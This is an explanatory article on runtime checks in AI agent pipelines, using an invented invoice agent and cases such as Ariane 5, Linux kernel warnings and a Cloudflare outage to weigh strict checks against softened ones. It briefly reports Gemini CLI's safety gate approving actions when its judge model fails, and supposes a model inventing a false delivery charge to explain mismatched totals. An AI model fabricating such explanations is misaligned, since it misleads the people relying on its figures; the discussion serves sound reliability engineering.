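# Runtime checks in AI agent pipelines: strictness, false alarms, retries and disabled assertions

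## What runtime checks do in an agent pipeline

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a larger program that acts on those replies. When a reply names a tool, such as a search, a database query or a transfer in the accounting system, the agent runs the tool and returns the result to the model for its next step. An agent pipeline is a program in which a language model takes many steps in sequence, calling tools and passing its outputs to later steps. A runtime check is any test of an output or of the system's state while the pipeline is running. Either ordinary code or a second model can do the testing.

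In conventional business software, programmers write the rules into the code as branches, permission checks and limits on data. In an agent, part of that logic moves into ordinary-language prompts, which the model interprets as it runs (*AgenTest*, 2026). In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. They found that 48% of the outputs could decide what the program did next or could run as code, and 73% of those went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect. They write that what the rest of the program needs from a reply "never holds by construction" and holds only where the program checks it.

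### An invoice agent and its checks

Suppose a company uses such a pipeline to process 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent takes 20 steps on each invoice: it identifies the type of document, extracts the supplier, dates, line items and total, finds the purchase order, calculates the tax, proposes an entry in the accounts, and so on to the payment. Three runtime checks follow every step, so each invoice goes through 60 checks and the company runs 600,000 a month. The company is invented, but the design is not unusual. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source invoice agent from Google Cloud with nine stages, four of which only validate.

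A constraint stated only in the prompt is weaker than one the program checks. If the prompt asks for dates in a certain form, the model will usually comply, but the program does nothing when it doesn't. Weng and colleagues call such a constraint prompt-only. They rank two other kinds above it. The program tests code-checked constraints, and the model cannot break capability-bound ones because it lacks the means. For example, an agent without a payment tool cannot pay anybody. In 27 of the systems, they found a total of 268 constraints that code could have checked but that appeared only in the prompt. One trading agent's prompt asked for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code tested only whether the reply contained a tool call.

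Checks of form take the least work to run. A schema is a formal description of the fields that an output must have and the type of value in each. For a tool call, according to *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a schema check tests whether the function exists, whether all required arguments are present, and whether the arguments have the right names and types. In the invoice agent, it makes sure that the total is a number and that the supplier field is not empty, but it does not test whether the total matches the one on the page.

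Other checks redo part of the work. Code can add up the line items and compare the sum with the stated total, test that the invoice date comes before the due date, or search the original document for the amount the model extracted. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the software vendor FlowX.AI, describes all three. When a check compares amounts, its strictness depends on how large a difference it allows. Suppliers round tax in different ways, so a check that requires amounts to match to the cent will reject some correct invoices, while a tolerance of fifty dollars will let some wrong ones through. Omran and colleagues allow two cents by default when they compare the agent's figures with known answers.

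Rules on tool calls concern what the agent does and in what order. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of a reservation system in which any call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that looked up the same reservation. The invoice agent might have a similar rule that it must look up the purchase order before making any payment. Checking such rules requires the history of calls, and the result may not be known right away. For example, a rule that every disputed invoice must eventually lead to a message to the supplier has not failed just because no message has gone out yet. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore includes a verdict for runs in which an obligation may still be pending. It also separates what the environment must supply from what the agent must do, so an outage in the supplier database need not count as the agent's failure.

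Code cannot settle some requirements. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. The usual practice is to ask a second model, called a judge. A code check takes microseconds, while a judge takes seconds and requires a paid model call. A judge may also answer the same question differently on another run, so Omran and colleagues report a violation only when three separate runs agree on it.

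Rhodes found that models are also unreliable at deciding which rules need a judge and which can be checked by code. He gave four models 832 conditions to classify. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance their agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the rules of a working agent, each model wrongly classified between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable by code. These percentages are rough because they rest on 24 conditions whose reference labels came from a model.

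Runtime checks are common, but sufficient ones seem to be rare. Weng and colleagues found that code runs checks both before and after the model call at 82% of the places they studied. They also had a model that could not see the code list the constraints each place needed, and human reviewers corrected the list. The code met all of its constraints at 5.3% of the places. Programs tended to check the form of a reply and neglect whether it made sense. The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because it depends on a reconstruction of what each place needs, and when the researchers traced the 1,697 gaps by hand, they ruled out 83% as routes to a security problem, although some of those could still spoil the result.

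### False alarms and missed errors

A check raises a false alarm when it fails a valid output, and it misses an error when it passes a wrong one. Tightening a rule usually reduces missed errors but causes more false alarms. Four measures describe how a check performs, and people confuse them because each is a proportion with a different denominator.

| Measure | Out of all the … | the share that … |
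|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | valid outputs | the check rejects |
| Recall | wrong outputs | the check catches |
| Precision | alarms | point to a real error |
| Base rate | outputs | contain the error that the check looks for |

An engineer who says a check is "wrong one time in a hundred" probably means its false-alarm rate, the share of valid outputs it rejects. The person who handles the alarms cares about precision, the share of alarms that flag real errors. Precision also depends on how common errors are. When errors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the check seldom rejects a valid output.

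A check's recall depends on the kind of error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted 374 tool calls so that each still fitted its schema. The part of the monitor that reacts to schema and tool errors fired on 3.2% of those runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption, so its recall for this kind of error was in effect zero. In the invoice agent, if the model reads 1,480 as 1,840, the total is still a number, so it passes the schema check. Only a check against the line items or the page could catch the mistake.

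### One invoice with the wrong kind of date

When a check fails or cannot run, a program that fails closed blocks the work, and one that fails open lets it continue. A fail-stop program halts at the first violation it detects. Programmers do not always choose among these behaviors deliberately. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional safety gate that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that the gate approved the action when the model's reply was empty, when the program could not parse the reply, and when the request failed. Five of the six paths through the code ended in approval.

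Instead of blocking or continuing when a check fails, a pipeline can try the step again. A retry is any repeated attempt at a step, and a re-ask is a retry in which the program sends the output back to the model and identifies the check it failed. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test set for office agents, used the usual form of this loop to generate its material. The model receives the original inputs and all the validation errors so far and returns a revised output, until the output passes or the program reaches its retry limit.

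Suppose one of the 10,000 invoices is dated "24 September 2026". The model copies the date correctly, and the accounting system at the end of the pipeline accepts that format. But one of the three checks on this step accepts only dates like 2026-09-24, because the programmer who wrote it had seen only outputs in that format. The check fails, which is a false alarm. The program asks the model again and reports that the date field is invalid, without giving the required format. The model rereads the page and returns the same date. After the last retry the step stalls, and the remaining steps can't run. By the end of the month, several dozen invoices from the same supplier are stuck, and the payment run is due that evening. An engineer comments out the check, marking the line of code so that the program skips it, and the invoices go through.

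She was right about those invoices, but the same rule had also stopped outputs in which the model put "30 days net" into the date field, and these will now pass. Nobody decided to accept those errors, and perhaps nobody will remember to switch the rule back on. People who get many false alarms also tend to respond less to true ones, which is known as alarm fatigue.

Better tools would have made the episode less harmful, though they might not have prevented it. In the system of Omran and colleagues, each correction rule has a flag that turns it off without deleting it, which at least leaves a record. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns people's corrections of a coding agent into checks, tests each executable check on three to nine cases before the check goes live. Some cases comply with the rule, some violate it, and some fall outside it. If a rule's meaning stays unclear, the system leaves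 it inactive. This testing would have saved the date rule only if one of the cases had contained a date written in words.

### Assertion or input validation

Software engineers argued about runtime checks long before there were agents, and much of the argument concerns assertions. An assertion checks a condition that should always hold while a program runs, such as that a computed minimum does not exceed the maximum. Herb Sutter explains in *GotW #97 Solution* that when an assertion fails, the program has a mistake somewhere, possibly in the assertion itself, and has reached a state nobody designed it for. Assertions are the wrong tool for checking whether a remote computer is available or whether a user has typed something sensible. Bright (2008), in *Assertions in Production Code*, likewise says that assertions test a program's logic and do not validate user input.

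Assertions check for bugs in the program itself, while input validation checks data that comes from outside. *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation* (Khlebnikov and Lakos, 2020) explains the difference, drawing on experience at the financial-data company Bloomberg. A program without bugs doesn't need its assertions, so its owner may remove them once sufficiently confident in the code. Input validation has to stay, because malformed data will keep arriving from outside however good the code becomes. Many programming languages let a team switch off all assertions with one setting when it builds the finished product. If somebody has used assertions to validate input, that setting lets malformed data in, and if the habit is widespread, nobody dares to use the setting. Khlebnikov and Lakos write that Bloomberg's internal defect reports list this confusion as a frequent reason for major outages,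 though they had no figures from other companies.

They tell the two apart by asking whether somebody could, in principle, prove the condition by examining a single unit of software that people package, test, deploy and use as a whole. Suppose a function computes a logarithm and asserts that its argument is positive. If the finished program calls it from only one place, and the code there has already dealt with zero, the proof is easy and the check is an assertion. No such proof is possible for a command typed by a person or a request from the internet. A configuration file counts as outside data while people can edit it, and as part of the unit once the team seals it into the package with the program.

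A check on a model's output is a form of input validation. Reading the company's code cannot prove that the model returns dates in a given form, and neither can bundling the model into the package, because the output also depends on a document that a supplier wrote. For security reasons, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the web security standards organisation OWASP, also advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and validate its responses accordingly.

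This determines how much of the older argument about assertions applies to agents. The main reason for removing assertions from finished software is that a correct program does not need them, but the invoice company needs some check on dates even if its own code is perfect. The main reason for halting at a failed assertion is that the program's state has gone wrong in some unknown way. A misread date does not imply this, and a program that receives bad input normally rejects it and carries on. The more practical points still apply to agents. Checks take time and can themselves be wrong, and people switch off the ones that get in their way.

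The resemblance to input validation has limits, too. Khlebnikov and Lakos assume that malformed input arrives at much the same rate whatever the developers do, but the company can lower its model's error rate with a better prompt or a different model, though it cannot prove the rate to be zero. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) likewise treats the model as a component that meets its obligations with some probability, and it allows a bounded number of repair attempts. A pipeline also still contains much conventional code. If the code that connects two steps delivers a different invoice number from the one it received, the cause is a bug in the program rather than a model's misreading. The check that found it is an assertion in the full sense, and the older argument applies unchanged.

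There are four main positions on how strict checks should be and what should happen when one fails. The first is to keep every check on in production and stop at the first violation, because a system known to be wrong should not keep acting. The second is to remove checks from production or have them only log failures, since a halt or a loop of retries can do more damage than the error. The third is to enforce the format while the model is writing, through constrained decoding, which blocks every token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step) that would break the format. The fourth is to match the response to the violation, so that a payment without a purchase order halts the pipeline, while a date in an unfamiliar format is logged for someone to review later.

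## The case for keeping checks on and stopping at a violation

In *Hints on Programming Language Design*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare (1973) criticized programmers for commonly testing with every check on, then removing the checks before anyone used the results. He called this absurd, because nobody trusts the output of a test run, while a wrong result in production "could be expensive or disastrous". He compared it to a sailing enthusiast who wears a lifejacket while training on dry land and "takes it off as soon as he goes to sea".

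He also had a practical objection. Teams often used one compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) for debugging and another for production. The two could give different results on a program with a subtle mistake, and the programmer then had nothing to help find it.

In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare described a compiler his team had built, whose programs checked every array access against the array's limits. Many years later, the team asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off these checks in production to gain speed. The customers unanimously said no, because they already knew how often out-of-bounds accesses happened in production. Hoare added that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such a basic precaution would have been illegal long ago.

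### What happens after a failed assertion

Suppose a programmer asserts that every invoice reaching the payment function has an approved purchase order, and writes the rest of the function on that assumption. If the assertion fails and the program keeps running, the remaining lines run in a situation nobody designed or tested them for. They may do no harm, or they may store a wrong value that other parts of the program use to compute more wrong values. Whoever notices the error, perhaps weeks later and in a different part of the system, has to work backwards to the cause. A program that halts at the failed assertion does no further damage, and the engineer starts looking close to where things went wrong.

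Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, based his method, design by contract, on such assumptions. Each function has a precondition, which the calling code must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function must satisfy. The precondition of the payment function might be that the purchase order has approval, and the postcondition that the bank balance falls by exactly the amount of the invoice. A failed precondition points to a bug in the calling code, and a failed postcondition to a bug in the function. Meyer advised against testing the precondition again inside the function, since duplicate tests clutter the code. A team that follows this advice and then switches off the contract checks has no other protection against a bad call. But Eiffel lets teams choose how many contracts to check at run time, so a team can adopt Meyer's method without accepting Hoare's conclusion.

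Loris Cro, a Zig programmer, also argues in *You Must Fix Your Asserts* (2026) that an unchecked assertion can mislead people who later work on the code. In his example, a programmer asserts that a function only receives items that earlier code has started. The assertion is wrong, but no test makes it fail and the released program does not check it, so nobody finds out. Later a second programmer relies on it and adds an operation that would be dangerous on an item that had not started. All the tests still pass, and the released program may now have a security hole. If the check had been on in production, the team could have discovered the false assumption before anyone built on it.

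Cro calls disabling assertions in production "an irredeemably bad practice", but he allows more exceptions than the phrase suggests. Instead of checking assertions, Zig can treat them as facts and use them to generate faster code, which will misbehave if one of them is false. He accepts this risk where speed matters more, and he releases his own website generator that way. For a chat application that will hold personal information, he plans to keep the checks on. He also accepts logging a failure and carrying on if a crash would be worse and somebody will read the log and fix the assertion. This last exception narrows his objection to programs that break their own assumptions without anyone learning of it, and a log that people read would meet that objection without stopping the program.

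### Halting one part of a system

Walter Bright, a Boeing engineer before he designed the programming language D, argues that a program that detects its own bug should shut down and let a backup take over, because nobody can rely on a program in an unknown state to judge whether it can safely continue. He draws on how engineers build airliners. They assume that each part will fail at some point, give the critical ones independent backups, and make sure that a faulty unit cannot interfere with its replacement. Bright offers this design as an answer to the concern that people who depend on a system may lose more from a halt than from the error that caused it.

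TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, takes a similar approach and always keeps its assertions on, according to Cro. Several computers, called replicas, each hold a copy of the data and agree on the order of transactions. TigerBeetle's developers drew inspiration for their coding rules from ten rules that Gerard Holzmann wrote at NASA for safety-critical code. One of the ten requires at least two runtime assertions per function, according to Dave's *Tiger Style!* (2023), which draws on a talk by TigerBeetle's Joran Greef. The developers also put a fixed upper limit on every loop and queue so that nothing can run forever, according to a summary of *TIGER_STYLE* (2023).

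The title of a 2025 TigerBeetle talk, *How I Downgraded a Safety Bug to an Availability bug… using Assertions!*, summarizes the case for stopping at a violation. A safety bug can make a database record or return wrong data, while an availability bug makes it stop answering. For a ledger, an outage is usually less harmful, since customers can wait an hour for a payment but may never trace a silent error in a balance. TigerBeetle checks conditions on a single replica in production. It checks conditions that span the whole group of replicas in a simulator, which runs the real code through network and disk failures. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, an outside test of the database, also describes the assertions as a way to limit damage from faults and bugs. It quotes the company's claim that even if a record became corrupted on every replica, "the system would safely halt".

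A backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main system. The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in 1996 had two navigation units running the same software, and both shut down on the same error. An agent pipeline has this weakness if its backup is a second copy of the same model reading the same page.

### Assertions and defect counts

Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two commercial components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. They found that files with a higher density of assertions had a significantly lower density of faults. According to Ganssle (2009), in *The Use Of Assertions*, the researchers looked at two releases of each product, with between 100,000 and more than a third of a million lines of code, and counted faults found after release. Judging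 by eye from their chart, he thought that code with fewer than about 10 to 25 assertions per thousand lines had far more faults, and that the benefit tapered off around 50 to 100.

The assertions themselves had detected only 6% to 14% of the faults, however, and Ganssle found this hard to reconcile with such a large difference in quality. He guessed that careful use of assertions goes along with better development practice in general. Chang supports this guess in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, Microsoft's own account of the research, reporting that the engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced, which contributed to the result. These engineers might therefore have written better code even without assertions.

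Larger studies have not settled the question. In *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues (2015) took the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and kept the 69 that had added at least ten assertions. They counted the assertions and past bug fixes in each function, controlling for the lines of code added and the number of developers. Functions with assertions had slightly fewer defects. But the tool that matched changes to functions made errors. For example, when a programmer added a new function, the tool could credit the change to the function above it in the file. The team wrote a more accurate tool and repeated the analysis on the same projects in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*. This time, functions with more assertions had slightly more defects.

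Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, studied 185 Apache Foundation Java projects and again found slightly fewer defects in functions with more assertions. They collected the project histories with the same command as the 2015 study, so the same misattribution may affect their result. The table gives the change, for each additional assertion, in the odds that a function had any recorded defect.

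| Analysis | Projects | Functions and similar units | Change in odds of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, original | 69, C and C++ | 909,421 | about 8% lower |
| Casalnuovo and colleagues, corrected | 69, C and C++ | 1,689,229 | about 3% higher |
| Kochhar and Lo | 185, Java | 1,903,098 | about 3% lower |

Code size and the number of developers matter far more than any of these effects, and Casalnuovo and colleagues concluded that the corrected data showed no evidence of a general effect on defects. The higher odds in those data are not good evidence of harm either, because programmers often add assertions while fixing a bug. In the 2015 study, the team read 96 bug fixes from Linux and MySQL that added assertions and could connect the assertion to the fix in 48 of them. Functions with a history of bugs therefore accumulate assertions, whether or not the assertions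 help afterwards.

These studies also count assertions in the source code, and many C and C++ programs ship with their assertions disabled. So even a firm correlation would be weak evidence about leaving checks on after release and no evidence about halting at a violation.

Experiments with planted faults come closer to showing cause and effect. In one that Casalnuovo and colleagues summarise, Java's basic runtime checks found 11% of the planted faults, and assertions found 53% of those the basic checks missed. Briand and colleagues counted the functions between the point where a program detected a fault and the line responsible for it, and found that assertions made faults significantly easier to locate. This supports the part of the argument about hidden origins. In a similar experiment, Baudry and colleagues found that adding more assertions helped only up to a point, and that their quality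 mattered more than their number.

The best evidence for keeping checks on in production comes from Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024). Google turned on bounds checks, the kind Hoare's customers had insisted on, in the standard C++ library across its server systems. The checks slowed its services by 0.30% on average, whereas Hoare thought in 1973 that cheaper hardware could justify slowdowns of 10% or 20%, and even 30% or 40%. They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new ones a year. After engineers fixed the bugs, the rate of segmentation faults (crashes caused by a program trying to use memory it isn't allowed to) fell by 30%.

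The 30% fall in segmentation faults is Google's own before-and-after figure, with no comparison group, and other changes during those months may have contributed. Some of the fall may also come from crashes being classified differently, because a program halted by a bounds check need not end in a segmentation fault. The bugs and the slowdown are easier to trust, since Google could observe both directly. However, Google ran the checks in tests first and fixed hundreds of bugs there, then extended them to production over several months, starting with a few services and leaving a small number exempt. Bounds checks are also unusually reliable, because an access outside an array is always an error in C++, whereas a date in an unfamiliar format may be valid.

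### An early mistake in the invoice agent

Suppose the second of the invoice agent's 20 steps reads the total as 1,840 when the page has 1,480. A check that compares the total with the sum of the line items fails. If the program only logs the failure and continues, later steps calculate the tax on 1,840, prepare the entry in the accounts and make the payment. The checks on those steps compare the tax with the total and the debit with the credit, and they all pass because every figure comes from the same wrong number. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order will not expose the mistake either if the order covers several deliveries. By the time of payment, 59 of the 60 checks have passed, so someone reviewing the log could easily conclude that the failed check was wrong.

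Hoare and Cro worry about this spread of damage, which could be worse in an agent than in ordinary code. A conventional function that receives a wrong total only calculates the wrong tax. A model that receives a total and line items that disagree may produce a false explanation for the difference, such as a delivery charge, which later steps will then treat as fact. The model may also detect and correct the mistake, which ordinary code does only if somebody wrote it to. If each of the 20 steps had a 1% chance of introducing an error, and no later step corrected any, about 18% of invoices would end up with at least one error.

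Halting at the second step does little harm, because nothing outside the pipeline has changed yet. Halting later can leave work half done. If the agent records a payment in the accounts and stops before making it, the halt leaves the books wrong until somebody reverses the entry or makes the payment. If the agent has already emailed the supplier, no program can take the message back. Stopping at a violation therefore works best when the checks come before actions that are hard to undo.

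Stopping at a violation also need not stop all 10,000 invoices. Just as TigerBeetle can lose one replica and carry on, the company can set aside one invoice for a person to handle and process the rest. This is safe only if the invoices are independent. If the agent keeps notes on each supplier and consults them the next month, a misreading saved from one invoice can affect later ones, and stopping that invoice does not remove the note.

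### Bugs recur, and a model's mistakes may not

When a program has a bug, the same input in the same conditions produces the same failure. Retrying doesn't help, so it makes sense to stop and call an engineer. Some failures in conventional software are intermittent, for example when messages between computers arrive in an unusual order. TigerBeetle's developers deal with these by replacing the unpredictable parts, such as the network and the disks, with simulated ones. Even an intermittent failure comes from a bug in the code, and fixing the bug removes the failure permanently.

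A model that misreads a total may read it correctly on the next attempt. If the check runs before any later step uses the output, the program can discard the output and return to its earlier state. That state is not corrupted, so the main reason for halting doesn't apply. It does apply if the step has already changed something outside the pipeline, or if the rejected figure stays in the text that the model reads next.

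How much another attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. If the model misreads one total in a hundred at random, two independent readings will both be wrong about once in 10,000 invoices. If a smudge on the scan makes the 4 look like an 8, the second reading will probably be wrong too. The model read the invoice dated "24 September 2026" correctly each time, but the rule rejected its answer each time because of a bug in the company's own code.

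Handling halts also brings the invoice company little lasting improvement. At Google, engineers fixed the bugs that the checks exposed, so each halt could be the last one from that cause. The invoice company can improve its prompt or change its model, but it cannot remove misreadings one by one. If one step in a thousand produces an error that a check catches, the company's 200,000 monthly steps will cause about 200 halts every month, and somebody has to handle them all.

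If a step fails the same check several times in a row, though, the failures are unlikely to be random. Something in the page, the prompt or the check is probably causing them, and an engineer can find and fix it like any other bug.

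## The case for removing or softening checks in production

Hoare's customers turned down an option to switch off their checks, but C, Java and Python all give programmers one. Some engineers use it because checks take time to run even when they pass. Others leave the checks on but have the program record a failure and continue, because they worry about what happens if a failed check stops it.

### Removing checks to save time

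In C, a failed assertion ends the program. If a programmer defines NDEBUG when building the program, the compiler removes every assertion. Lemire (2023), in *Runtime asserts are not free*, points out that the compilers GCC and clang keep assertions even when they optimize a program for speed, and that some people who package software for distribution insist on keeping them. Java skips assertions unless a flag enables them at startup. Python checks them unless run with the option -O, which drops every assert statement.

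Lemire timed a loop that copies an array of numbers. Copying took 0.3 nanoseconds per number, and 0.9 once he added an assertion that each number was below a limit. This is close to a worst case, since copying a number is about the least work a loop can do, and the comparison may also prevent the compiler from copying several numbers at once. *Disabling Asserts* (Nick, 2020) reports a performance gain of 5% to 15% from removing assertions in another program. Defining NDEBUG was not enough, because the program still called the function that supplied the condition. Most code would speed up less. Google's bounds checks barely slowed its services, and a programmer in the Rust forum thread *Measuring the cost of non-debug asserts in production code* says the slowdown generally matters only in loops that run very often.

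In *Rust's Two Kinds of 'Assert' Make for Better Code*, the programmer Laurence Tratt objects to having a single switch for all assertions. He separates assumptions about how he built his program from assumptions about the world it deals with, such as that every item in a warehouse has a barcode. He expects ordinary testing to expose mistakes about his own program, but he is much less sure about barcodes because he knows more about programming than about warehouses. Switching off all assertions on release therefore removes the checks he needs most, just as real users arrive. By default, a Rust program checks a `debug_assert` only in the builds that developers use for testing, while it always checks an `assert`. Tratt uses `debug_assert` freely and keeps `assert` for assumptions that are important or doubtful.

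Removing assertions also means that the team tests one program and ships another. Tratt has more than once pasted code that changed a variable into an assertion, so the program behaved differently without the assertion. Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, adds two dangers in the 1997 draft of his critique of *The lessons of Ariane*. Assertions change a program's timing, so tests with assertions on may miss failures that depend on the order of events. He had also documented compilers that produced correct code with the language's own runtime checks on and wrong code with them off. Khlebnikov and Lakos recommend repeating the integration tests with the checks disabled. Garlington had considered testing twice in 1997 and pointed out that it is difficult to test a safety-critical system completely even once.

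Ordinary code checks add almost no running time to the invoice agent. If each takes ten microseconds, the month's 600,000 checks take six seconds in total. Checks that call a second model as a judge are much slower. If one of the three checks on every step does this and waits two seconds for the answer, each invoice takes 40 seconds longer and the company pays for 200,000 extra model calls a month.

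Suppose the agent also copies the supplier's phone number from each invoice, and the company files the number but no later step uses it. Asking a judge whether the number belongs to the sales office or the accounts department wastes money, and the company should drop that check. A code check on the number's format costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to remove it. If the team wrote it as a Python assert statement, starting the program with -O would remove it along with any assert that checks the payment total.

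### Warnings in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and every other program depends on it. Linux developers can mark a condition that should never occur with BUG, which stops the work in progress and may bring down the machine, or with WARN, which logs a message and lets the kernel continue. They now discourage BUG in new code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected a proposal to rename BUG in *coding-style.rst* (2022), since the aim was to get rid of it "because it kills the machine".

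His reason concerns the people using the computer, but kernel developers also found that BUG often fails to stop things cleanly. They designed it to end only the thread (one of the many strands of work inside the kernel) that hit the problem, but this turned out to be too risky, according to the Linux kernel's documentation. The thread may hold locks, which make other threads wait for shared data, or it may have changed a setting and not yet restored it. Killing the thread very commonly destabilizes the system or breaks it entirely, and then nobody can debug the problem or even get a usable crash report. This weakens one of the main arguments for halting, that it brings the engineer close to the cause.

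Molnar (2015), in *debug*, objects to developers adding BUG lines for conditions they believe will never occur. If the code is perfect, he argues, the line is unnecessary, and if it may not be, the kernel should warn and "limp along". Hildenbrand, in *coding-style.rst*, recommends warning only the first time, with code to recover where that is reasonable. He also describes a version of BUG that kernel developers treated as less important because it could be left out at build time. Fedora, a widely used Linux distribution, builds its kernels with those checks included, so they could crash its users' machines too.

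Torvalds leaves the choice to the machine's owner, who can set an option called panic_on_warn that makes every warning halt the kernel. Many owners do, including Android and many cloud providers, according to Elder (2024) in *Documentation*. A cloud provider with thousands of machines would probably rather lose one than keep one in an unknown state. But because of this option, a developer who writes WARN can't be sure the kernel will keep running. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that developers adopted WARN because BUG was so destructive, and that some of them now discourage WARN for the same reason. Elder's patch points developers to ordinary log messages, which never halt the kernel.

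The main objection to continuing after a failed check is that later code may act on a wrong state. Khlebnikov and Lakos observe that code for handling defects is hard to test and especially likely to contain mistakes, because it runs only when the program is defective. They see a good case for reporting the failure and continuing when a team adds a new check to code that has long worked, because the check is then more likely to be wrong than the code.

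The phone-number check is an easy case for a warning because nothing depends on the number. If the check fails, the pipeline should log the failure, mark the number as unverified and proceed to the payment, with no need for recovery code. It could also warn only once per supplier, like the kernel variant that warns once, so that a supplier with an unusual phone format does not fill the log. The company should make sure that no other software treats a warning as a failure. An agent framework that retries a step whenever it finds a warning in the output would have the same effect as panic_on_warn.

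### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its ignition sequence began on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two identical units that measured the rocket's position and movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One function in that software aligned the units with gravity and north before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown paused in its last seconds, the crew could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the function, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

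The function converted a number called horizontal bias, which grows with the rocket's sideways speed, from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one whose maximum is 32,767. The developers had found seven variables for which such an operation could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted the computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity and because they reasoned that these three either could not get too large or had a wide margin. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and its flight path was not part of the unit's specification.

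About 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second later. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, saving a record and stopping its processor. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

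The board considered the failed conversion a cause of the accident but wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The units could not be restarted in flight because they could not work out their orientation again. The engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a spare unit can handle, but both units ran the same software and the same mistake disabled them both. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. It recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, never letting a sensor stop sending best-effort data, and considering ways to confine an error to the task in which it occurs.

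In *Design by Contract* (1997), Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer draw a different lesson from the Ariane 5 accident. They defend the decision to leave the variable unprotected, since engineers who have proved that something cannot happen need not check for it. The proof held for Ariane 4, but the code did not record the condition it depended on. They call the accident a reuse specification error and argue that a precondition limiting horizontal bias would probably have prevented it. They concede that the project would probably have switched the check off in flight to save processing time, but their argument relies mainly on reviewers, who would have seen the precondition and compared it with the new rocket's flight path.

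In the published version of his critique, Garlington doubts nearly every step of this. The developers thought an excessive value improbable, so they might not have written the precondition. Reviewers at the unit's supplier would not have had the Ariane 5 flight path, because the partners had agreed to leave it out. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer print would also have missed the error, because it tests the number after conversion to an integer, and the failure happened during the conversion. It also sets no lower limit. Jézéquel answered that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed. That is a fair description of a two-page column, but the column does use the word "probably", and Garlington gives good reasons to doubt that claim.

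His most useful objection is about how to respond when a check fails in flight. Ariane's software detected the error, and its response destroyed the rocket. He notes that the board's remedy, sending best estimates, could have hidden the random hardware faults that concerned the original designers. When a gyroscope breaks, the system should switch to its spare. But the shutdown rule covered every kind of error and could not distinguish a broken part from a design mistake present in both units.

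Ariane 5 gives little support for removing checks, because the team had left out the protection partly to save computing time. It is much better evidence against a rule that stops the process whenever any check fails. In the invoice agent, the phone number resembles horizontal bias after lift-off. Nothing later in the process needs it, so a failure there should not stop the payment. The simplest precaution is to stop running the check, or even extracting the number, once it has no use. The pipeline must also keep error messages apart from data. If the check returns "invalid number, error 4012" in place of the phone number, and the next step passes the whole record to the model, the model may take 4012 for an account code or an amount.

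### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted automated traffic. Its account (2025) of its outage on 18 November begins with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. One of Cloudflare's systems estimates whether a request comes from a bot, using a list of traits called features. Every five minutes a query generated a new list, which Cloudflare sent to all its machines. After the change, the query also returned entries from a second set of tables, because its author had assumed that only the first set would be visible. The new list contained duplicates and was more than twice its previous size.

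The software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, so the limit looked high enough. When a longer list arrived, the newer version of the program detected it and then called `unwrap`, a Rust function that ends the running thread if an operation has returned an error. Visitors to many sites received error pages from about 11:28. The database was only partly updated at first, so some of the lists were good, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare suspected an attack. Engineers ended the main outage at 14:30 by manually loading an older list, and the remaining services were back by 17:06.

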